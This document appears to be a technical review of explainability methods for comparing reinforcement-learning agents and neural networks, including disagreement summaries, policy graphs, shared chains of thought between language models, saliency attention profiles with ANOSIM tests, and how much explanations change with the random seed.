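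Part of the reason is probably that an agent's rules applied, on average, to only about 48% of the steps in new games. One agent was also much more skilled, keeping the pole up for the full 500 steps while the other averaged about 131. This one pair shows that agents with similar rules can behave very differently, but not how common this is.

### Situations where agents disagree

Another approach, which doesn't use rules, is to find situations in which the agents choose different actions. *I Don't Think So* does this with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every step, the program looks up the action that the other agent, the Disagreer, would have chosen. When the two actions differ, the program lets the Disagreer play on from that state for a few steps (5 in the game Frogger and 10 in a driving simulator) and saves the result. The Leader then continues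 from the state where the agents disagreed.

After 10 games the agents swap roles. The Leader determines which situations come up, so a single round would miss disagreements in situations that only the other agent reaches.

This can produce far too many disagreements for a person to watch, so the algorithm ranks them. It uses the agents' Q-values, which are their estimates of the future reward from taking an action in a given state. Each agent's Q-values are first put on a scale from 0 to 1:

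Q′ = (Q − Q<sub>min</sub>) / (Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>)

An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values for state s. If the Leader ends up in state s<sub>L</sub> after the split and the Disagreer ends up in s<sub>D</sub>, the importance of the disagreement is

|V(s<sub>L</sub>) − V(s<sub>D</sub>)|

The ranking uses the final states because many disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both still end up in the same place.

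The rescaling is necessary because Q-values depend on each agent's reward function and learning algorithm. Suppose agent A's Q-values run from 0 to 1,000 and agent B's from 0 to 10:

| Final state | Value to A | Value to B | Raw sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by A | 520 | 2 | 522 | 0.52 + 0.20 = 0.72 |
| Reached by B | 500 | 9 | 509 | 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 |

Agent A's Q-values almost entirely determine the raw sums, which slightly favour the state that A reached. After rescaling, the state that B reached scores clearly better. Rescaling is imperfect, though, because a single extreme Q-value can stretch an agent's scale and squeeze its other values together.

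Adding the two agents' values also affects which disagreements people see. If A gives its own final state 0.9 and B's final state 0.1, and B gives the reverse, each state's values sum to 1, so the importance is 0. Such a case ranks at the bottom even though the agents strongly disagree about which outcome is better. The highest-ranked disagreements are those where both agents value the same outcome more highly but only one reached it. The ranking is therefore useful for finding mistakes, but it is poor at showing where the agents' preferences differ.

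The user studies roughly fit this pattern. In one, 74 people watched clips of Frogger agents and picked the better player from each of three pairs. The agents had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some participants saw the five most important disagreements from each round, with both agents on the screen. The rest saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that selects situations for each agent separately, based on the gap between its best and second-best Q-values. The people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which its frog leapt between logs.

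Part of the advantage may come from how the clips were shown rather than from the choice of situations. Only the disagreement clips showed both agents at once, which probably makes any comparison easier.

The other study used cars with different driving styles. After watching both types of summary, 45 people judged which of two cars showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. The disagreement clips did significantly better in one comparison, but mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane. In the other comparison, they did worse on one question, but not significantly. Participants had no clear overall preference between the methods.

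### Differences in ability and preference

When two agents choose different actions, one may be less capable, or both may be competent and have different priorities. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate these cases. They collect disagreements in much the same way as DISAGREEMENTS does, then count one as preference-based if it meets three conditions:

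- The agents are confident in their choices. For each agent, a softmax function turns the Q-values in that state into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the average of the two agents' largest numbers must be above 0.8.
- The agents' values for the state where they disagree differ by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- After up to 10 steps, agent A's value for the state it reached and agent B's value for the state it reached differ by less than 0.1.

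The last condition compares each agent's evaluation of its own outcome, so it can detect the differences in preference that cancel out in the DISAGREEMENTS ranking. If one agent rates its outcome much lower than the other agent rates its own, Gajcin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ability.

They tested the method on a car that has to merge into a lane with another car in it. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. They then trained agents with increasing weight on progress in the reward function and compared each with the cautious agent, with another agent trained on the same reward, and with one that had only a tenth of the training. These are the numbers of preference-based disagreements out of all disagreements:

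| Weight on progress | Against the cautious agent | Against an agent with the same reward | Against an undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The agent with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, while the agents with higher weights sped up and merged in front. The method therefore found preference-based disagreements in exactly the comparisons where the agents' strategies differed. A simple count of disagreements would be misleading, because in the table, agents with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed about as often as agents with opposite strategies.

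Gajcin and colleagues produce an explanation by comparing the states that the two agents reached after these disagreements and listing every feature with a statistically significant difference. One explanation was that the cautious agent prefers states with a smaller x, y, heading and speed and a larger steering angle. This is accurate but not very helpful unless the reader knows that a smaller y means further back on the road. With hundreds of disagreements, a feature can also be listed when the difference is too small to matter.

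The thresholds are the main weakness of the method. Gajcin and colleagues set them by hand and say they would like to learn them automatically. The confidence condition also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, but its Q-values would be ten times as far apart, so the softmax would make the agent look more confident. A threshold that works for one pair of agents may therefore not work for another.

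### Policy graphs

If an explanation is detailed enough to predict what an agent will do, researchers can test it by building a second agent that follows it. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao did this with policy graphs in CartPole in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021). A policy graph is a simplified map of an agent's behaviour. Each node is a combination of descriptions, such as "pole falling left" and "cart moving right". Each link is an action, labelled with the probability that the agent takes it and the probability that it leads to the next node.

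Climent and colleagues built a graph for each agent from 2,000 games. A program can use the graph to answer questions such as what the agent will do in a certain state, when it takes a certain action, and why it didn't take a different one. To check the answers, they built an agent that finds its current state in the graph and takes the original agent's most common action there. Earlier work had compared such answers with sentences written by human experts.

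The new agent often dropped the pole. The vocabulary of 10 descriptions from the earlier work could not describe a pole that was leaning but steady, even though the original agent seemed to have learned to use that position. Adding two descriptions fixed the problem. Asking people whether the explanations sounded sensible might never have revealed this gap.

Climent and colleagues repeated the test using 12 descriptions and 105 agents with different amounts of training. The original agents succeeded in 78.65% of games and the graph agents in 78.16%. Mixed agents chose at random, at each step, whether to follow the original agent or the graph. They succeeded in 72.95% of games, compared with 5.54% when random actions replaced the graph's, which shows that the graph's moves were compatible with the original strategy.

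Individual games looked less similar. Although all the agents faced the same starting conditions, the correlation between how much the original agent and the graph agent moved the cart was only 0.26, and for the movement of the pole it was 0.55. The graph agents also did better than the original agents at some stages of training, so they weren't exact copies. A policy graph may therefore be good enough to compare two agents' general strategies, but it is less reliable for explaining why they acted differently in a particular game.

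### Sharing written reasoning between models

Language models can use each other's explanations directly, because they can read them. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's chain of thought to other models and checked whether they reached the same answer. They used five open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and compared four conditions:

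- The model receives an empty chain of thought.
- The model writes its own.
- The model receives one that another model wrote.
- The model receives one that several models wrote together. Some models suggest possible next sentences, and another model adds the suggestion that it finds least surprising. This repeats until the reasoning is complete.

A chain of thought often states the answer, which the other models could copy. Pal and colleagues therefore had another model, o4-mini, delete any sentence that stated the answer and leave the rest unchanged. Given GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the smallest model answered 39% of medical questions correctly with the full text and 26% with the answers removed. The accuracy of larger models changed much less. Even without the answer, though, the text may contain every step of a calculation except the last, so the model reading it has little left to work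 out.

Pal and colleagues used 100 of the medical questions in MedCalc-Bench, each of which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value, such as a risk score. They measured how often pairs of models gave exactly the same answer. Agreement was 25% at baseline and 66% with shared reasoning. For comparison, a single model's answers with and without random sampling matched between 20% and about 50% of the time.

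The effect was smaller on a task in which models infer an instruction from five pairs of inputs and outputs. Agreement rose from 54% to 62% with the jointly written reasoning. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for MedCalc-Bench, because this task gives partial credit for answers with similar meanings.

Much of the agreement on MedCalc-Bench was on wrong answers. Average accuracy was no higher than about 41% in any condition, and two models can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is. At 66% agreement, the models must therefore have given the same wrong answer to at least about a quarter of the questions. Bad reasoning could also make a better model less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the questions correctly with an empty chain of thought, but only 24% with the smallest model's reasoning.

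Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench by RL and gave their reasoning to the same five models before and after:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Agreement among the five readers | Accuracy of the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 11% → 39% | 30% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 46% | 25% → 44% |

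Training made both models' reasoning much better at leading readers to the same answer, but for the DeepSeek model it didn't make that answer any more likely to be correct.

In a small user study, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare ranked four types of reasoning on medical problems. They also rated how clear each type was, how easy it was to follow and how confident they were that they understood it. The types that produced more agreement between models generally got better ratings, and the ratings correlated more closely with agreement than with accuracy. But four types are very few for a correlation. The participants also judged the reasoning without having to use it, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge to solve the problems. They may have preferred reasoning that sounded clear, whether or not it was right.

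Pal and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree because they share a bias towards a particular explanation. This is a concern here because at least three of the five models belong to or build on the Qwen family. The experiment measures how the text affects its readers, not whether the model that wrote it relied on that reasoning.

Some interpretability results can be transferred between models without being put into words. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, 2026) took patterns of internal activity that indicate a correct answer or a positive review in one language model, and translated them for another with a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts. Across 11 open models, the translated patterns often worked nearly as well as the second model's own, provided that the prompts used to fit the map included the kind of text the patterns were meant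 to be used on.

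## Do agents that were trained differently get different explanations?

Agents trained in different ways may depend on different things, and a good explanation method should show these differences. Beylier and colleagues tested this with several hundred agents. Saliency maps differed far more between agents trained with different learning algorithms than between agents that differed only in the seed. Changing the reward had a similar effect. It is less clear which part of the training caused the differences. An older study of robot arms also found that two agents can have different maps even when they behave the same way.

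### From heatmaps to attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues turn an agent's saliency maps into an attention profile, a short list of objects and each one's share of the saliency. "Attention" here means saliency, not the attention layers in language models.

Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the network's output, divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. They use it in two stages:

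1. They trace the output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons in the Atari agents, and keep the neurons that account for 90% of the output.
2. They trace each of those neurons back to the pixels and add up the scores within each object.

An object's score on one screen is then

Σ (relevance of neuron k to the output) × (relevance of the object's pixels to neuron k)

summed over the neurons they kept. Suppose one neuron accounts for 0.7 of the output and another for 0.3. If the ball's pixels receive half of the first neuron's relevance and a tenth of the other's, the ball scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The profile averages these scores over all screens.

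Every agent for a given game gets the same 50 inputs, each made of four consecutive frames. The frames come from games played by 20 agents that use A2C, a learning algorithm related to PPO. Half of these 20 agents are untrained. Each input must contain all the chosen objects, with no overlap between them. Since the inputs stay the same, any change in an agent's profile during training must come from its weights.

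Because shared inputs may be unfamiliar to some agents, Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with new inputs collected each time. The final profiles were much the same, although the amounts for DQN and QR-DQN differed at some points during training.

### Four algorithms and four games

The main experiment trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on each of four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man), for a total of 160 training runs.

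In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and paddle, before their scores improved much. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted back towards the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, while the figure for A2C and PPO stayed at about 20%. Lower skill might partly explain the result for DQN, which levelled off at about 200 points, compared with about 400 for the other three.

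When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while the A2C and PPO agents held up equally well. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. The profiles had therefore correctly indicated which agents would fail and which change would cause it. Beylier and colleagues did not run such a test on the other three games.

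The differences between algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods, in a smaller test with five agents per algorithm on Breakout and Space Invaders. Two use gradients and one blurs parts of the screen. All three measure influence on the last hidden layer rather than on the output, so the differences can't be only a result of explaining different kinds of output.

The exact shares did depend on the method. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the screen, gave the bricks more weight in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did. Beylier and colleagues suspect that saliency from the ball or the score display spread into the bricks. In a separate check on Pong, all three alternatives put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which the profiles normally exclude.

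### The ANOSIM test

Beylier and colleagues used ANOSIM (analysis of similarities), a statistical test from ecology, to compare whole profiles rather than a single object. *Chapter 6* of PRIMER-e's manual for a statistics package illustrates the test with animals collected from the seabed at several sites. Beylier and colleagues treated each agent as a sample and each algorithm as a site.

The test starts with the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents. Forty agents per game form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The distances are ranks from 1, for the most similar pair, to 780. With M as the number of pairs,

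R = (mean rank of between-group distances − mean rank of within-group distances) / (M/2)

In this case, there are 180 pairs of agents with the same algorithm and 600 with different ones, so M/2 is 390. If every same-algorithm pair were closer than every different-algorithm pair, the same-algorithm pairs would have ranks 1 to 180, with a mean of 90.5. The rest would have a mean rank of 480.5. The difference is 390, so R would be 1. If the algorithm had no effect, R would be close to 0.

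| Game | R |
|---|---|
| Pong | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 |
| Breakout | 0.90 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 |

These values are too high to come only from a split between DQN and QR-DQN on one side and A2C and PPO on the other. If the two sides were completely separate but the algorithms within each side were indistinguishable, the 400 pairs that cross the split would have a mean rank of 580.5, and the other 380 pairs would have a mean rank of 190.5. Of the 600 different-algorithm pairs, 200 would be in the lower set, so the mean rank of all 600 would be 450.5 and R would be (450.5 − 190.5) / 390 = 0.67. In all four games, explanations must therefore also differ between DQN and QR-DQN, between A2C and PPO, or both.

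R can also depend on how much the agents within a group vary, and the documentation for vegan, another statistics package, warns that ANOSIM may not separate this variation from a difference between groups. In a coral reef example from PRIMER-e, an R of 0.43 between two years came mainly from greater variation in one of them. Variation alone is unlikely to explain an R of 0.80 or more, because a widely scattered group has many large internal distances, which lower R.

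### Why every p-value was 0.01

To find out whether R could be this high by chance, the program shuffles the algorithm labels among the agents and recalculates R. If t of T shuffles give an R at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (t + 1) / (T + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the 1 is there. If the labels are meaningless, the real R is equally likely to hold any rank among all T + 1 values, so it has a 1/(T + 1) chance of ranking first. Leaving out the 1 allows p-values of zero and usually produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate would be 2/21, or about 9.5%.

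Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so the lowest p-value they could get was 1/100 = 0.01. They report this value for every game, which means that none of the shuffles matched the real R, but it can't show whether the evidence is stronger in one game than another. Some figure captions give p < 0.01, which is impossible with 99 shuffles.

A lower limit on the p-values would have been easy to get. According to the documentation for scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, the software they used defaults to 999 shuffles, which allows p-values down to 0.001. More shuffles need no extra training, and there are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to divide 40 agents into four groups of ten. With R this high, more shuffles would almost certainly have lowered the p-values. The R values are more informative anyway, since they show how large the separation is.

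### Counting training runs, not frames

Each agent contributes one profile to the test, even though it was shown 50 inputs. Counting every input separately would give 2,000 profiles per game instead of 40, but the extra profiles would add little independent evidence.

If a study compared 50 heatmaps from one PPO agent with 50 from one QR-DQN agent, a test on all 100 would probably find a highly significant difference. But it might also find one between two PPO agents trained with different seeds, because all 50 heatmaps from an agent depend on the same weights. So the test would show that the PPO and QR-DQN networks differ, not that the algorithms do. Using more frames would measure each agent more precisely, but only more training runs can show how much agents trained with the same algorithm vary.

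Ecologists have the same problem. In an example from PRIMER-e, researchers took up to three samples of seabed animals at each of three polluted and three unpolluted sites, giving nine polluted and seven unpolluted samples. Sites differed even within the same category, so the study had only three real replicates of each kind. Six sites can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. The real division had the highest R of the ten, 0.74, but the p-value was still 0.10, the lowest possible.

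The same limit applies to agents. A study that compares two algorithms with three training runs each can't get a p-value below 0.10 with this test, however many frames it uses. With four runs per algorithm, there are 35 possible divisions of the runs and the minimum p-value is about 0.03. With five, there are 126 and the minimum is about 0.008.

The p-value for a difference between agents depends on what counts as one observation. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained robot arms with and without random changes to colours and textures, then compared the filters (small grids of weights that detect visual patterns) in the resulting networks. They pooled the filters from 40 training runs and counted each filter as a separate observation. For a measure of spatial structure in the second layer, this gave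 a p-value of 3.32 × 10⁻⁹, although the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was only 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference may be real, but filters in the same network train together and aren't independent, so counting them separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Algorithm or settings?

The four algorithms in Beylier and colleagues' study also had different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. For example, A2C's learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, was 14 times QR-DQN's. Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its settings. This is common in benchmarks, but the main experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the learning rule from those of the settings.

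A follow-up experiment shows that the size of the replay buffer strongly affects what agents attend to. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in this buffer and learn from it repeatedly, while A2C and PPO learn from recent experience. Beylier and colleagues varied the buffer size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps, with three agents per size. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, so DQN and QR-DQN resembled A2C and PPO much more closely when their buffers were small. Small buffers also made DQN agents less sensitive to the colour of the bricks, with a weaker effect for QR-DQN.

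The amount of old experience in the buffer seems to explain much of the gap, though three agents per buffer size are too few to say how much. We therefore can't conclude that learning to predict rewards makes agents depend on the bricks. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also treated hyperparameters as a possible cause of differences between Atari agents' saliency maps.

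The profiles are also limited by the choice of objects, which the researchers listed by hand. For Ms. Pac-Man, they listed the player, ghosts, lives, fruits and score, but not the pellets that the player has to eat. Two agents could differ greatly in how much they depend on the pellets without their profiles showing it directly. When Beylier and colleagues randomly removed object labels in a simulated car-parking task, the profile seemed to change most when the list was short. A list of objects also can't include distances or speeds, which an agent may well depend on.

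Large objects may receive more saliency just because they are large. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong greatly increased its saliency even before the network was trained. This matters little for comparisons between agents, since they all get the same screens. But a 60% share of saliency for the bricks in Breakout doesn't show that they matter more to the agent than the ball.

### Different rewards

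Beylier and colleagues also kept the algorithm the same and changed the reward. They built three versions of Pong and trained 50 A2C agents on each. The original ball earns a point for getting past the opponent and loses one for getting past the agent. The versions differ in what they do with a second ball:

| Version | Second ball | Reward for the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
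| Distractor | Bounces off both paddles | None |
| Dual | Passes through the opponent's paddle | +1 for each hit, −1 for each miss |

Agents trained on the distractor version paid most attention to the original ball, and those trained on the dual version to the second ball. ANOSIM showed almost complete separation between the two groups (R = 0.97, and again p = 0.01 from 99 shuffles). The same preferences appeared with the other saliency methods, though less clearly. However, the reward isn't the only possible cause, because the second ball also moves differently in the two versions.

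In a behavioural test, 20 agents per version each played 100 rounds in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball that received more attention. This is weaker evidence than the result with the recoloured bricks, since anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted their choice without a saliency map. More interestingly, the distractor agents still paid some attention to the second ball, and sometimes went for it, although it earned them nothing.

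Beylier and colleagues swapped the balls' colours and found the same preferences. They take this as evidence that the agents had learned which ball was relevant rather than reacting to pixel values. But the software converts the screens to grey before the agents see them. With the standard conversion, the white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow one about 226, so the swap changed the agents' input very little. The similar brightness might also be one reason why the distractor agents never fully ignored the second ball.

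*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) also compared agents trained with different rewards, using simulated driving. The three agents had the same architecture and training data and were tested on 50 recorded traffic scenarios. The paper measured the weights of the network's attention layer instead of saliency. An agent with a reward for navigation gave the planned route up to 4.7 times as much attention as one without. The direction of this difference makes sense, but with only three agents, some of it could come from the random seed.

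The study by Benabdelouahad and colleagues also shows that treating all frames alike can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. When they pooled the time steps from all scenarios, the link between collision risk and attention to other road users looked much weaker than it did within each scenario. Pooling can obscure the link because scenarios can differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. The researchers therefore calculated a correlation for each scenario and averaged the results.

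### Moving the buttons

In a third set of experiments, Beylier and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, a screen shows a colour and the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches it. The agent receives camera images and proprioception (information about the position and movement of its own body). If the buttons never move, the agent can learn where to reach for each colour without looking at the buttons.

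Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. The agents trained with moving buttons attended to them significantly more (p = 0.009), with a difference of 1.31 standard deviations between the groups. They call the test a paired t-test, which would require each agent to have a partner in the other group. Their numbers fit a test for two independent groups, which is also the more natural choice here.

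This result is less certain than the ones from Breakout. Repeating the comparison with a gradient-based method gave an average difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive. The agents also differed greatly in skill, with average scores of 76.4 for fixed buttons and −4.5 for moving ones. The extra attention could therefore reflect an earlier stage of learning as well as a different strategy. A more direct test of whether agents trained with fixed buttons reach from memory would be to move the buttons and count how often the agents miss.

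### When saliency doesn't match behaviour

Dai and colleagues' study of robot arms gives a reason not to read too much into differences between maps. Each agent controlled a simulated arm, either Fetch or Jaco, and had to reach a red ball. Some trained with domain randomisation, in which the colours and textures of everything except the target kept changing. This is a common way to prepare robots for the real world, which looks different from a simulator. Some agents had only the camera, while others also received proprioception.

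To test the agents, Dai and colleagues placed a red cube in the scene as a distractor. They made saliency maps by covering small parts of the image in turn. These are the four cases in which the maps and the success rates didn't match:

| Agents | Saliency on the cube | Success without the cube | Success with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, no randomisation, camera only | Large | 99.5% | 27.4% |
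| Jaco, no randomisation, with proprioception | Minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Fetch, randomisation, camera only | None | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomisation, with proprioception | Visible | 99.7% | 96.3% |

The camera-only Jaco agents and those with proprioception failed about equally often when the cube was present, although the maps suggest that it should have disrupted the camera-only agents much more. The Fetch agents whose maps showed saliency on the cube lost less performance than the others, but the margins of error overlap.

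The comparison isn't quite fair, because each map comes from the best of five training runs, while the success rates are averages over all five. But Dai and colleagues also tested the best run of each kind with the cube in nine different places. The two Jaco agents succeeded 18% and 20% of the time, so the mismatch remains. The two Fetch agents succeeded 50% and 49% of the time. These rates are also nearly equal, but they are far below the averages in the table, for no obvious reason.

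A saliency map can also show only faintly something that an agent depends on. Jaco agents with randomisation and no proprioception have to find their own arm in the image, and their success rate fell from 65% to 0.7% when the arm was invisible. Yet Dai and colleagues say the saliency around the arm was so faint that it is easy to miss.

The saliency method itself can create differences between agents' explanations. Dai and colleagues first covered parts of the image with a blur, as in earlier work on Atari agents, but some agents seemed to mistake the blurred spot for the target. Replacing the blur with a patch from an average image removed many of these false signals. Without that change, two agents could have received different maps because they reacted differently to the blur, not because they normally depend on different things.

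Dai and colleagues judged the maps by eye from a few example images, but each attempt to reach the ball took up to 20 steps, so an agent could ignore the cube in one image and still head for it later. Adding up the saliency on the cube over many images, as Beylier and colleagues do for objects in games, might have made the maps agree better with the success rates. Doing this for all five training runs would also have shown whether the two Jaco maps differed because of proprioception or just because of the seed.

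## How much do explanations change when a network is retrained with another seed?

If two robot arms have different saliency maps, the cause could be a difference in their training or just the seed. Knowing how much a new seed usually changes an explanation helps to tell which is more likely. In published experiments, a new seed changed anywhere from almost none to more than half of the top features. Most of these experiments used classifiers or language models, which are simpler to study than RL agents because their training data don't depend on their own actions.

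### Why explanations can change at all

A neural network can usually reach the same accuracy with many different sets of weights, and the seed affects which set training produces. Watson and colleagues compared networks trained with different seeds to recognize handwritten digits. The final layers were very similar, which fits with the networks' similar predictions, but the earlier layers were not. An explanation that depends on the whole network can therefore change even if the predictions don't.

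*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can give the same answer for every input and still have completely different gradients. Many saliency methods are based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each feature.

The idea works even with a single feature. Suppose a classifier receives the position of a ball, x, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). It answers "right" if its output is positive and "left" if it is negative. Classifier A's output is simply x, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. Classifier B can be built from A in three steps:

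1. Choose a function with any gradient you like. Here it is −x, which has a gradient of −1.
2. Shift this function up wherever A answers "right" and down wherever A answers "left", far enough to get the correct sign. With a shift of 2, the output is 2 − x on the right and −2 − x on the left.
3. Join the two pieces with a steep ramp in a narrow strip around x = 0.

| Ball position | Output of A | Output of B | Answer of both | Gradient of A | Gradient of B |
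|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | Left | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Left | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Right | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Right | 1 | −1 |

Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so B keeps the gradient of −1 everywhere outside the strip. The classifiers always give the same answer, but their gradient explanations have opposite signs.

The general theorem covers any number of features and any chosen function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. The new classifier has the same gradient as the chosen function at every point more than ε/2 from the nearest point with the other answer, where ε can be arbitrarily small. In the two-feature case, if the chosen function depended only on the ball's colour, a gradient explanation would attribute the answer entirely to colour, even though colour never changes the answer.

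The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them. Classifier B's output jumps in the middle and then moves back towards zero as the ball gets further from the centre, even though the answer should become more obvious with distance. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such an extreme function.

The two classifiers also give the same answers but different outputs. If two networks gave exactly the same output for every input, their gradients would be the same too. If A and B were agents that chose moves at random according to their outputs, they would behave differently.

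The theorem also does not apply to every explanation method. If the Integrated Gradients path runs from a ball on the left to a ball on the right, it crosses B's ramp, and the ball's position gets a positive attribution for both classifiers.

Black and colleagues found large differences between real networks. On a dataset of German loan applicants, models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. These models didn't always make the same predictions, so this isn't a direct example of the theorem.

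### Experiments from 2019 to 2023

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with ten seeds each, on tasks such as judging film reviews and identifying diabetes from medical notes. They explained the predictions with attention weights, gradients and LIME. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. If this figure is the Jaccard distance they define (1 minus the IoU), two lists of ten words would still share about six or seven.

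Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) found similar results for chest X-rays in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*. They tested five saliency methods on networks that detect pneumonia, and all five produced considerably different maps for two independently trained networks with the same architecture.

They also compared two architectures. The maps were most similar with Grad-CAM, and least similar with SmoothGrad and a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM takes the patterns that a late layer of the network detects, weights them by their influence on the output, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The similarity probably doesn't mean that Grad-CAM ignores the network, because its maps degraded the most when Arun and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

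Watson and colleagues retrained models with a new seed, a new order of the training data or a different dropout rate (the share of neurons that training switches off at random). These are some of their results with SHAP, where a consistency of 1 means that a classifier can't tell the models' explanations apart:

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94% | 0.94 |
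| Small convolutional network | Digits | 98% | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99% | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |

The type of change made little difference. Watson and colleagues conclude that the randomness of deep learning may be the problem, since the support vector machine's explanations stayed consistent. But training a support vector machine normally has a single best solution, so a new seed gives almost the same model. The support vector machine's high score mainly shows that SHAP gives consistent explanations when the model barely changes.

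In these results, the networks with nearly perfect accuracy had less consistent explanations than the network that was wrong about a quarter of the time. This could be a real difference between the tasks, but the metric may also be picking up small differences that are easy to detect in images of digits.

Müller and colleagues isolated the effect of the initial weights by training every network for a given dataset on the same data in the same order. They trained 100 small networks on each of three datasets (types of dry bean, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger ones on news articles. They then kept only the networks within five percentage points of the best accuracy.

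The remaining networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable, with average Jensen-Shannon distances between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in most cases their explanations varied greatly. Changing only the initial weights can therefore change an explanation, even when accuracy and outputs barely change.

### High agreement when only the last layers change

Re Depaolini and Hasson found much higher agreement in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026). They used six pretrained image networks to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. They kept each network fixed and trained only a few new layers on top of it, repeating this ten times per network, each time with a new seed and a new division of the 1,367 images into training and test sets.

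The table shows the average agreement between the ten versions of each network, measured by pixel correlation and by the IoU of the top 5% of the image:

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU | LIME correlation | LIME IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
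| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

All of these scores are far above the IoU of about 0.03 expected from random maps. But the ten versions share most of their weights. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of patterns from the fixed part of the network, so the seed can change only how much each pattern contributes. Retraining the whole network would probably change the maps much more.

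Agreement between different networks was far lower. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten Grad-CAM maps for each network before comparing them, which removes much of the variation between seeds, but the correlations were still only low to moderate. With a method that masks small patches of the image, correlations were close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks (0.35).

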